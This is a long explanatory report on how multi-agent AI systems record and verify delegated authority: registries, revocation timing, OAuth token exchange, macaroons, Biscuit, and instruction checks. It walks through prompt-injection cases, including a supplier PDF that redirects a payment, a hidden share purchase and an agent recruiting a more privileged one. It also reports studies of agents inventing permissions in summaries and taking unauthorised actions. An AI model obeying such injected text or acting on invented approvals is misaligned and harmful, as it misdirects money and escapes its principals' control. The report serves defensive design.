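If the coordinator makes four payments a minute, the payment system saves permissions for 15 minutes, and a withdrawal takes one minute to reach the registry, the coordinator could make 4 × (15 + 1) = 64 payments after Ana withdraws D1. At €5,000 each, that is €320,000. Saving permissions for only one minute reduces the maximum to eight payments, or €40,000. If the payment system checks the registry before every payment, only the one-minute delay remains, and the maximum falls to four payments, or €20,000.

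If systems query the registry every time an agent acts, an agent that opens 100 files a minute would generate 1,500 queries in 15 minutes, compared with one query for a saved permission. The registry also becomes a single point of failure. If it goes offline, every system that depends on a live answer must either stop work or trust agents it can't check.

In Singla's draft, the required check depends on risk. For low-risk operations, a service consults a list of revoked agents, which the registry has to update within 15 minutes. For sensitive operations, the service must query the registry on every interaction and refuse the request if it can't confirm the agent's status. The riskiest permission the agent requests determines which rule applies, and an operator may not choose the looser rule just because it is faster. Ana's company would therefore benefit from putting the permissions to read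 and to pay in separate tokens, because a token that covered both would require the stricter check every time the coordinator opened a file.

VERA does its heaviest computation when a revocation arrives. For a graph of 1,000 agents, the prototype took less than a millisecond to work out who loses authority and about 230 milliseconds to check the evidence, nearly all of it spent on signatures. Services can then save the result and reuse it, which keeps the computation for each request low, but only after the service has received the revocation.

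Some effects outlast even an immediate revocation. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. A saved copy of a document also survives the loss of access to the original. If Ana withdraws D1 on Thursday, after the coordinator has scheduled Friday's payments, the payment system has to check the delegation again on Friday before it moves the money.

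### One company, one vendor or a federation

Singla's draft lets a principal, a service or a group of organisations run the registry. Ana's employer is the obvious choice for agents that work only inside the company. It knows who works there and what each person may approve, and it can end Ana's delegations the day she leaves. But even a single institution can find it hard to keep one registry. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, an official, as saying the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

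A company could instead rely on the directory of the vendor whose platform runs its agents. The vendor can register each agent automatically when a customer creates it, so nobody has to remember to. The directory won't include agents from other vendors, though, and the customer inherits the vendor's default settings. In AppOmni's demonstration on ServiceNow, the platform's defaults let a ticket agent find and recruit a more powerful one. A directory that helps agents find each other needs a separate record of which agents may give work to which others.

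NIST reported in August 2026 that many technology vendors were building systems with registries of agent identities. It based this impression on public comments and conversations with the industry. The report shows what companies can buy now or will soon be able to buy, but not how many have filled in a registry and kept it up to date. Microsoft's tutorial, BIAN's record and Singla's draft also describe designs rather than registries in use.

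If the scanning firm runs the reader, neither its registry nor Ana's employer's has the whole chain. In a federation, each organisation keeps its own registry and accepts signed records from the others. The members first need a way to find the right registry. An agent identifier in Singla's format doesn't include the registry's name or address, so a service that receives one has to look it up elsewhere.

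They also need to agree on whom to trust. VERA requires services to obtain each organisation's public key in advance, and it relies on a federation-signed list of all the agents with a valid path. A federation therefore doesn't need a central database, but it still needs some kind of central authority to admit members, distribute keys and sign the list.

The practical arrangement for Ana's company is probably to keep its own registry for the coordinator and the invoice agent, and to exchange signed records only with the few outside firms whose agents it uses. Consumers' agents are harder to handle. NIST notes that a business has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings.

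### Can an agent's identifier expose the person behind it?

A registry that connects every agent to a principal could also let others track the principal. Flanagan worries about identifiers that allow different services to link a person's activities. Websites and data brokers already do this with web browsing, but an agent's requests may reveal more. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight under a certain price that accommodates a medical condition, and that they are traveling to a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

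Flanagan addresses this by separating authority from identity. A service can confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who granted that permission. The scanning firm, for instance, needs to know that the reader may open a folder and that somebody will pay the bill, but it doesn't need Ana's name. Her employer's registry could keep the name and give the firm a reference number that the employer can trace if something goes wrong. It could also use a different number for each outside firm, so that two firms couldn't compare records and discover they were both dealing with Ana.

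The published designs don't all make this easy. Singla puts the chain of delegations, with a principal at its root, inside the credential that an agent presents. For sensitive operations, the principal must use an identifier based on a web domain. An employee could perhaps appear under the company's domain, but a private individual who used a personal domain would show every service the same recognisable name. VERA's evidence is about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph, so a service that checks one withdrawal may learn a good deal about who works with whom. Liu and colleagues measured this disclosure but didn't try to prevent it.

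Even when a person's name is hidden from outside services, the registry still holds it, along with a list of everything the person has asked agents to do. The employer already has records of Ana's payments, so it would learn little from a registry of her invoice agents. But if someone uses a personal agent to manage an illness or look for another job, whoever runs the registry could learn things that no single service would have known. Deleting records soon after an agent finishes would limit the damage, but the auditor needs to be able to look up the agent long afterward.

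## How can a later agent prove who authorised it?

If a service can't query the registry, an agent has to send evidence of its authority with each request. Suppose the company's payment service also stores invoices, and the invoice agent asks it for one. Ana isn't online to confirm the request, so the payment service has to work out from the request whether the agent's authority comes from her and whether it covers reading this invoice.

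An agent usually carries a token as evidence of who authorised it. In the most established design, a central server issues a new token at each hand-off. In some newer designs, each agent adds an entry to the token it received, without contacting a server.

### A new token for each hand-off

OAuth is a family of standards that lets people give an application access to an account without handing over their password. A company that uses OAuth runs an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. Token exchange, the extension by Jones and colleagues, lets an agent swap a token it has received for a new one. For Ana's agents it could work like this:

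1. The authorisation server gives the coordinator a token with Ana as the principal and the coordinator as the agent acting for her.
2. The coordinator sends this token to the invoice agent along with the task.
3. The invoice agent sends the server two tokens, the one it received and one that establishes its own identity.
4. The server checks both and issues a new token for use at the payment service.

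Leaving out the signature, the new token might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1773144000,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices:read orders:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-01",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinator-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that may accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The first "sub" names Ana, the token's subject. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, the invoice agent. The entry nested inside it identifies the coordinator, which acted earlier. If the reader agent exchanged this token for another, its name would go in the outer "act" entry of the new token, and the other two would each move one layer in.

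The server signs the whole token. The payment service can check the signature with the server's public key, then check that the token is meant for it, hasn't expired and covers reading invoices. If the invoice agent had sent the first token in step 3 without proof of its own identity, the server could have issued only an impersonation token, which has no "act" entry for the agent.

The agents sign nothing in the new token. The payment service relies on the authorisation server to record the hand-offs correctly, so anyone who took over the server could invent a chain that led back to Ana.

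### Why the payment service can't simply count the agents

Jones and colleagues treat the nested entries as a history. A service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only".

This rule affects how a company can enforce a depth cap. Suppose only agents up to depth 1 may see suppliers' bank details. The payment service would break the standard if it counted the nested entries and refused the reader, which has depth 2. The authorisation server can apply the cap instead, by looking up the remaining hops in the registry before it issues the reader's token. It could also put the agent's depth in a separate top-level field, which the payment service is allowed to use. Token exchange doesn't define such a field, so the company would have to invent one and explain it to any outside firm that received the token.

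Counting entries would be unreliable anyway. Suppose the invoice agent exchanges its token to reach the payment service, then exchanges the new token to reach a document store. A server that adds a layer each time will list the agent twice, so it will appear to have depth 2 instead of 1.

The rule also matters if the company suspects that an attacker has taken over the coordinator. The payment service can't reject the invoice agent merely because the coordinator appears in its history, so someone has to withdraw the delegation.

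The standard doesn't require the authorisation server to check that the two tokens in step 3 belong to the same piece of work. Without that check, an agent that got hold of a token about Ana might be able to add itself to her chain. The optional "may_act" field gives partial protection by naming a party allowed to act for her.

Several people have proposed ways to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain across several exchanges. The June draft defines six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record the acting agent in different kinds of OAuth token.

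### Tokens that an agent can restrict by itself

With token exchange, the invoice agent can't give the reader a narrower token unless the authorisation server issues one. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the agent narrow the token itself, without going back to the server.

The issuer of a macaroon keeps a secret key, k. It uses a function called HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Anyone who has the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. For Ana's agents, the codes might be:

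s₀ = HMAC(k, "token 481, issued for Ana")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "March folder only")

The issuer gives the coordinator s₀. The coordinator adds the words "read only", uses s₀ as the key to compute s₁, and sends the invoice agent the text and s₁, but not s₀. The invoice agent adds the folder restriction in the same way and sends the reader s₂.

The reader can see both restrictions and add more. To delete "March folder only", it would need s₁, the code that matches the shortened text, and it can't compute s₁ from s₂. The protection lasts as long as nobody leaks the earlier codes to the reader.

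To check the macaroon, the payment service starts from k, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. Then it checks that the request obeys every restriction. Because the service must have k to do this, whoever runs it could also make new macaroons with any authority they liked. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore considers every verifier a potential forger. That may be acceptable inside Ana's company, but the company wouldn't want to give k to an outside scanning firm. The codes also don't show which agent added which restriction.

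Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public key. The block also contains the public key from a one-time key pair, and the first holder receives the matching secret key. To add a restriction, the holder writes a new block containing another one-time public key and signs the block with the secret key it received. It then passes on the longer token and the new secret key, but not the old secret key.

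If the coordinator adds a read-only block in this way, the invoice agent can't remove it. To use the token without that block, the agent would need the old secret key, which it never received. It can add its own blocks, but the payment service applies the checks in every block, so extra checks can only reduce what the token permits.

Biscuit's restrictions are written in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and a single block can limit the tools and budget and set an expiry time. But Biscuit is only a token format. As Prakash points out, it has no rules for identifying agents or for sending tokens between different agent systems, so two companies that adopted it separately would have no ready way to use each other's tokens.

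### Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash proposed a protocol in March 2026 to supply those missing parts. It shares the name Agent Identity Protocol with Singla's IETF draft, but the two are separate designs. Prakash's protocol has a compact mode for a single hop and a chained mode for several.

A compact token is one signed record of the issuer, the agent, its scope and budget, the maximum depth and the expiry time. Nobody can change it after the issuer signs it. If Ana gave the coordinator a compact token and the coordinator then needed to delegate part of the task, the issuer would have to replace the token with a chained one.

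The chained mode uses Biscuit. By the time the reader finished its work, Ana's token might contain these blocks:

| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana, or a company system acting for her | Scope, budget, expiry, at most 2 further hand-offs |
| 1 | Coordinator | Invoice agent may read invoices and orders, in order to compare them |
| 2 | Invoice agent | Reader may open one folder, in order to find the bank details |
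| 3 | Reader | A fingerprint of the result, its cost, and whether anyone has checked it |

The last block is optional. Each delegation block must include a purpose, and a service must reject the token if the purpose is blank. The purpose helps an auditor, although an agent could write something false or meaningless. The service also rejects a token whose later blocks widen the scope or exceed the maximum depth. Prakash's default maximum is 3, which would let the reader delegate once more.

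The budget is a ceiling for each token, and services don't add up what an agent has spent. If Ana allowed €20,000 for the whole month, a token with that ceiling wouldn't stop the coordinator from making five payments of €5,000. The company would need other software to keep the running total.

Prakash tried six attacks on the protocol, 100 times each. In one, an agent with permission only to search tried to use an email tool. In another, an agent tried to delegate a second time when the limit was one. The other four used an expired token, the wrong key, a token with an altered character, and a delegation with no stated purpose. The protocol stopped all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped 400 but let through all the attempts with a second delegation or no stated purpose.

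These results show only that the software applies its own rules. A program that rejects an expired token once will normally reject it the next 99 times, so the experiment is closer to six tests than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens have no rules about depth or purpose, so they were certain to fail those two tests. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, and none of the attacks used prompt injection to make an agent misuse a valid token.

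The measurements of speed and size are more informative. With two delegation blocks, as in the reader's case, a token was about 1.2 or 1.3 kilobytes, depending on the programming language, and a service could check it in less than half a millisecond. Prakash also ran an orchestrator and a specialist agent ten times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and checking the token took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2,749. Everything ran on one machine, so the figures leave out delays between distant computers, but the cryptography is fast enough to use on every request.

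### Comparing the approaches

| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit | Prakash's chained mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent delegate without the issuer? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a service check a token offline? | Yes, if the token is signed and the service has the server's public key | Yes, but it needs the issuer's secret key | Yes, with the issuer's public key | Yes, once it has the signers' public keys |
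| What history can it see? | Earlier agents, if the server lists them | Restrictions, but not who added them | Restrictions, and identities if developers add them | Agents, limits and stated purposes |
| How does authority end early? | The service asks the server | The service looks up a list | The service looks up a list | The service looks up a list, which is optional |
| What does another company need? | A trusted link to the issuing server | The secret key | An agreed way to identify agents | The same protocol and a reason to trust the first signer |

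OAuth token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested "act" entries, so Prakash is too harsh in stating that it leaves no record. A fairer criticism is that servers don't have to include these entries and the agents in the chain don't sign them.

Offline checking is fast and works even when the issuer's server is down, but a service that only checks offline can't learn that Ana has withdrawn her delegation. Prakash relies on tokens that last less than an hour to limit this problem. An identity document can also give the address of a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's released software doesn't check it. At the earlier rate of four payments a minute, a token with an hour left allows up to 240 more payments after Ana withdraws her delegation, so a payment service should also query the registry.

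Token exchange is probably the simplest choice inside Ana's company, because the company already needs a server that identifies its staff, and that server can apply the depth cap whenever it issues a token. Chained tokens are more useful when agents create many short-lived sub-agents, or when the next agent belongs to someone else.

### When the next agent belongs to another company

Suppose the outside scanning firm runs the reader, and the reader passes some handwritten pages to an agent at a third company, which has no contract with Ana's employer. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that in existing systems, often only the issuer's own policy stops a later agent from having more authority than an earlier one. An outside company can't confirm from the token that the issuer followed that policy.

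*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two sets of proposals with the nine requirements in Reece's draft. One is PEDIGREE, Rampalli's own design for a delegation chain. The agent sends every earlier token along with its request, so the receiving company can check each signature and confirm that no step widened the scope. It can do both offline. The chain expires as soon as any token in it does.

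The receiving company still needs a reason to trust the first signature. Reece's requirements are meant to avoid special arrangements between two companies, such as Ana's employer sending its public key in advance. Rampalli lists more general methods, such as public logs of keys, open federations and credentials from a recognised issuer. A public log can show that a key has belonged to the same web domain for two years, which makes it harder for an impostor to appear overnight, though not that the domain's owner is a reliable business.

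Rampalli considers first contact between strangers solved only for low-stakes actions, and only if the companies use one of these general methods. The problem remains open for high-stakes actions. PEDIGREE also does not yet firmly require a service to refuse a request when the service's revocation information is too old, though Rampalli plans to add that rule. Rampalli is assessing their own design, so the gaps they admit are more persuasive than the passes they report.

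### What a valid chain proves

If all the signatures in a chained token are correct, the payment service can confirm that the authority came from whoever controlled the first key, that no recorded hand-off increased it, and that nobody has altered the record since.

Ana may not hold the first key. In Prakash's worked example, a computer system acting for the user signs the first block. The chain then leads back to Ana only if that system signs nothing in her name without her consent, and the payment service can't check this by examining the token.

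The agent presenting the token may not be the one named in it. A thief who copies a token in Prakash's protocol can use it until it expires, unless something else prevents it. Rampalli leaves checking the presenter's identity to the connection between the two computers, where the agent must prove that it holds the right secret key. Even with that proof, a hand-off can go unrecorded. The invoice agent could let another agent decide what to request, then send the requests under its own name, and the recorded chain would be one step shorter than the real one.

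A chain also doesn't show that Ana approved a particular payment. She may have authorised the coordinator to pay known suppliers without seeing the €4,200 bill it paid on Tuesday. Rampalli's comparison includes a separate signed receipt for this purpose, in which one or more named people approve one exact action beforehand. The receipt contains a digest, a short code computed from the details of the action. The digest would no longer match if an agent changed the bank account after Ana approved the payment, but it wouldn't reveal a false account number that the reader had supplied before she approved it.

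A chain also doesn't show that an agent understood its task. If Ana only wanted the coordinator to check the March invoices but it pays them, every signature will still be correct as long as its scope includes payments. Prakash says that the protocol can't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. In Unit 42's demonstration, the financial assistant could have presented a valid chain when it bought shares that its user never asked for.

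The reader's final block similarly shows only that the reader reported a certain result and that nobody has changed the report. Prakash's protocol lets the invoice agent check the result and add its own signature, but doesn't require it to.

### Is there a standard for chains of several agents?

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that no deployed standard existed for verifying a delegation chain with several hops. Of the main standards, it rated only a pair of related systems for identifying running software as ready for production, and these don't cover authorisation. It rated OAuth as partial because OAuth handles one hop well but not several.

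They also overstated the gap by calling multi-hop chains "completely unaddressed". Token exchange can list several agents in order, and it has been a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of IETF standard, since January 2020 (Jones and colleagues). But the agents don't sign that list, and a service may not use it in its decision, so it falls well short of verification. The narrower claim was correct in April.

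It still appears to be correct in December, despite much new work. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identifying software across different systems, has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as the basis for a draft of its own. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to develop the text. Kasselman and colleagues describe how to apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents and how to extend them, and they deliberately define no new protocol.

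Most of the other proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026), who include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, propose a way for an agent to get a token from another company's server without an administrator setting up each agent first. The draft covers agents acting on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other standards, so it wouldn't connect the reader to Ana.

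The proposals now overlap so much that two unrelated ones are both called AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). One is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. The IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September to examine whether OAuth's older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion there doesn't mean acceptance. A company that builds on one of these drafts today may have to change its software if the groups settle on something else.

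*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a separate proposal for reconstructing a delegation chain after the event. Kühlewind observes that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but have no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegations and the resulting actions across organisations. AUDIT would create a shared format for audit records and a way to pass the information that links those records from one service to the next. If a payment went to the wrong account, Ana's employer and the scanning firm could then combine their logs and find the step where the account number changed.

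The IETF declined the first request for a session on AUDIT in July 2026, but included the topic in the programme for IETF 127, its November meeting in San Francisco. The session was a "Birds of a Feather", the IETF's name for an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and gave the most time to the scope and charter of a possible working group, so what AUDIT would cover was still undecided. Flanagan, writing after the meeting, expects that deciding when to use the mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

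A common format would also have to cover agents that don't use modern tokens. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the AUDIT proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one hop relies on a browser cookie or an API key. Such chains are likely to be common, since Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys. If the reader opened Ana's folder with a key that 20 other agents also used, the access log couldn't show which agent had opened it, even if every other hand-off in the chain carried a valid signature.

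## How should an agent check an instruction it receives?

Tokens and chains establish what an agent may do, but the agent also has to decide which messages to act on. Suppose Ana's invoice agent receives two messages on the same morning.

One instruction is a line in a supplier's PDF that asks for invoice 117 to be paid to a new bank account. The reader agent has copied this line into its report. The other instruction comes from the coordinator, with a valid signature. It says that the new account is correct and tells the invoice agent to mark the invoice as matching without comparing the account with the one on the order. The coordinator sent this instruction because it had read the supplier's line in an earlier report and taken it for a fact, not because anyone had taken over the coordinator.

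The invoice agent, or the software around it, can ask five questions about each message:

1. Who sent it?
2. Has anyone altered it on the way?
3. Is it fresh, or a copy of an old message?
4. May this sender ask this agent for this?
5. Does it fit the task?

An agent can answer the first three questions with cryptography, provided the registry supplies the right public key. It can answer most of the fourth by checking the registry. The fifth needs judgement by a model or a person, although fixed rules can help answer it.

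| Question | What answers it | Supplier's line in the PDF | Coordinator's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Signature and registered key | Unknown; the reader signed its report, not the PDF | The coordinator |
| Has anyone altered it? | Signature | Unknown | No |
| Is it fresh? | Signed expiry time and message number | Unknown | Yes |
| May the sender ask for this? | Registry | No, Ana has delegated nothing to the supplier | Yes, as far as the registry shows |
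| Does it fit the task? | Judgement, with some fixed rules | No, the invoice agent's task is to compare, not to pay | No, it cancels the comparison |

An agent that obeyed every correctly signed message from its coordinator would approve a fraudulent invoice, giving the coordinator a report showing no problems on which to pay it. A signature on the PDF wouldn't help much either, because it could prove only that the line came from the supplier, who has no right to give Ana's agents orders.

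### Signatures and replayed messages

The coordinator's software signs a message by combining a digest of the text with the coordinator's secret key. The invoice agent's software fetches coordinator-01's public key from the registry and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone who held the secret key signed exactly this text. The signer could still be a thief, and even a genuine signature doesn't show what led the coordinator to write the message.

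The coordinator should sign the instruction together with the names of the sender and recipient, the delegation, an expiry time and a message number that it never reuses. If the signature doesn't cover the recipient, an attacker can deliver a message meant for one agent to another. If it doesn't cover the delegation, the invoice agent, which works for both Ana and Ben, could carry out an instruction from Ana's work as part of Ben's.

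The expiry time and the message number protect against replay, in which an attacker copies a signed message and sends it again. The copy still has a valid signature because nothing in it has changed. If the coordinator told the payment service to pay invoice 117, a replay could make the service pay it twice. To prevent this, the service keeps a list of the message numbers it has accepted and refuses any repeat. It can drop a number once the message has expired, so the list stays short. At four messages a minute and an expiry time of ten minutes, the list holds about 40 numbers. Multiple copies of the same agent would have to share one list, or an attacker could replay a message to each of them.

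A replay can also bring back an instruction that the sender has since corrected. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Suppose the coordinator sends the invoice agent the wrong price list on Monday and the right one on Tuesday. If an attacker replays Monday's message on Wednesday and nothing filters it out, the agent will treat the wrong list as the latest instruction.

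Some repeated requests are honest retries. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may retry an operation because it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. For example, the payment service might have paid the invoice and then lost its connection before replying. If the coordinator asks again under the same payment reference, the service can recognise the request and return the earlier result. A retry under a new reference would look like a request for a second payment.

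### What the registry can answer

To find out whether the coordinator may give this instruction, the invoice agent's software looks up D2, the delegation named in the message. It checks that D2 is still valid, that the coordinator gave it to the invoice agent, and that it covers the requested action. A delegation lets only its giver issue instructions, so the reader, which got its task from the invoice agent, can return results to that agent but can't order it to do anything. The same rule would have stopped the hidden share purchase in Unit 42's demonstration, where the order came from an agent that the financial assistant had asked for news.

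A registry can also separate the right to contact an agent from the right to ask it for something. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SAGA, that authorises the two separately. Ana's employer could use this to let the outside scanning firm's reader send in its reports but not assign work.

Ordinary software should run these checks before the model reads the message. If the model ran them, it would read the attacker's text while deciding, and a line such as "the registry has already approved this" might change its answer. The message's claims don't affect software that compares a key and a delegation number.

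An agent can use the registry to check only what its entries cover. D2 lets the invoice agent read invoices and orders, and the coordinator may direct that work. No entry covers whether the coordinator may tell the agent to skip one of the comparisons. A company could add such a rule after an incident, but it would find it hard to anticipate every harmful instruction.

### Does the instruction fit the task?

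The coordinator appointed the invoice agent to compare invoices with orders, so an instruction not to compare them should look odd. The invoice agent can notice this without knowing that a supplier misled the coordinator, but it needs a statement of its purpose from a source other than the latest message, such as the registry's purpose column or the purpose in one of Prakash's tokens.

OpenAI's rules for its models include a similar test. An instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-authority instruction, or if the model suspects it is a mistake. Ana wants to pay her suppliers, and presumably not a stranger who has changed an account number. But an agent three steps away from her may know only what the agents in between passed on.

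Zhou and Zhang's survey covers several attempts to automate parts of this judgement. One of them, Task Shield, checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. That would catch an invoice agent trying to email someone the staff directory, but the new account is a harder case because paying invoice 117 is part of what Ana asked for. Zhou and Zhang note that an action can be relevant to a task without being authorised.

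ToolFence instead checks where the sensitive values in a request come from. Ana's employer could require that every account number in a payment come from its own supplier records, never from an invoice or an agent's message. Then neither the supplier's line nor the coordinator's message could redirect the money, however the models interpreted them. This rule is the best protection in this example, as long as no agent can edit the supplier records.

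The supplier's line is still useful, because suppliers do change banks and someone should check whether this one has. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may inform a decision and a source entitled to approve it. The invoice agent should report that the account on the invoice differs from the one on the order, and leave the decision to someone authorized to make it.

The agent should check the instruction against a source that the supplier's text hasn't influenced, such as the company's records or Ana herself. Asking the coordinator wouldn't settle the matter, because it would repeat its mistake in another correctly signed message.

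Some bad instructions will pass all five checks. If the coordinator asks the invoice agent to handle invoice 117 first because it was described as urgent in the PDF, nothing about the request is unusual. The company then has to rely on limits on what a deceived agent can do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The companies that make the models also train them to rank instructions by source. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principal" more broadly than this report does, to mean anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the users who talk to them.

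Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, whether they are a person or a program. A Claude model that coordinates others is therefore an operator or user for each of its sub-agents. They should trust it to some extent but not unconditionally, much as an employee treats a manager or a business treats a customer. An operator doesn't have to give reasons for an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have one, but the model should give the instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do. An instruction such as "Don't compare the bank account" could do a lot of harm, so the model should give it less benefit of the doubt.

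A sub-agent's report to its coordinator has less authority than an instruction passed down. The coordinator should treat the report as information, like a document or a search result. If the report contains instructions, the coordinator should take note of them but has no duty to follow them. Under these rules, the coordinator in this example made the first mistake. It could learn from the reader's report that the PDF contained a new account number, but it shouldn't have accepted the supplier's word that the number was right.

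Anthropic also says a model should be wary of giving more than a user's level of trust to an unverified message in the operator's name that appears in the user's part of a conversation. The model can be less wary if the message calls for more caution. In Anthropic's example, an operator allows swearing, but an unverified message in the operator's name forbids it. The model can comply, since it would stop swearing if the user asked.

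Suppose Ana has her own conversation with the coordinator, and a message appears there in the finance director's name. The coordinator should not rely on the message if it raises her payment limit to €20,000. It can comply if the message asks it to hold all payments until Monday, because Ana could have asked for that herself. Accepting such requests makes false alarms easy to raise, and someone could use one to harm a supplier by delaying its payment. Someone at the company should review any such hold within a day or so.

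Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on agents that work together than its January 2026 constitution contains. It may use some of its narrower guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely, so it may have trained its models on rules that don't appear in the constitution.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has a stricter order:

| Authority | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the *Model Spec* |
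| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
| Developer | The company that builds the application |
| User | The person who uses it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override |
| None | Results from tools, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text |

A model should ignore instructions from sources with no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them. If Ana writes "follow the filing instructions in the attached document", the document gains authority only over filing.

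These ranks depend on the label the application puts on each message, not on proof of who wrote it. In Ana's system, the ranks would be correct if the developer delivered the coordinator's task to the invoice agent as a user message and the reader's report as a tool result. If the developer instead pasted the report into a user message as plain text, the supplier's line would have the same authority as the task. The application therefore has to check where a message came from before labeling it.

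OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, alongside harmful instructions from users or developers and failures of the model itself.

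Mowshowitz also found a new rule that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The invoice agent may not make payments, so it shouldn't try to persuade another agent to make one. Under another rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. An agent that reads in a PDF that all payments are simulated should therefore still act carefully.

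OpenAI may have weakened this protection by moving the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but relays an assessment by Opus, an AI model, that it changes nothing in practice. It would matter more in a system that gave a coordinator's messages the same rank as a user's, because a misled coordinator could then lift the restriction for its sub-agents.

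Both companies' rules describe how their models are meant to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that Claude models may fall short of the constitution.

### When an agent reports that Ana said yes

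Suppose the coordinator asks the payment service to pay €4,200 to the new account and adds that Ana has approved it. Even if the message is genuine, it shows only that the coordinator reported an approval, not that Ana gave one. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer, and the coordinator is neither. Claude Code likewise doesn't count any agent's message as the user's consent.

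The report could be wrong even if nobody lied. Ana might have said yes to checking the invoice, and the coordinator might have taken this as a yes to paying it. She might have approved paying €4,200 to the old account. Or she might have approved last month's invoice from the same supplier. Each agent that passes on the report can drop another detail, until only "approved" is left.

The report is still useful as evidence. It might justify preparing the payment to be ready when Ana confirms, or looking for her approval in the company's records. It might be enough to act on when the action is harmless and easy to undo, such as moving an invoice to another folder, but it isn't enough for a payment to a new account.

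The coordinator can do better by attaching a receipt that Ana signed for this exact payment, like the one in Rampalli's comparison. The payment service should accept each receipt only once. Otherwise, someone could reuse her approval of March's bill to pay April's.

### False approvals in an agent's own notes

An agent can misreport an approval even in notes it writes for itself. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces most of its history with a summary and continues from that. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave.

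Chu gave two open-weight models a series of artificial tasks and recorded what each agent had permission to do. A rule flagged suspicious summaries by the models, and two AI readers compared these with the record. They confirmed invented permissions in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. The readers saw only the flagged summaries, so they may have missed other cases.

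Chu tested whether a false permission changed what the agent did next by restarting the agents from the same point with neutral filler in place of the sentences containing it. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu chose the first comparison after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but the later set also showed a drop. False permissions weren't the only cause, since the agents still took unauthorised actions in 11 of the later runs without them.

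The evidence that invented restrictions change behavior is weaker. Chu's preplanned test found no significant effect (p = 0.58), and a follow-up found a significant effect that Chu calls fragile (p = 0.027). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

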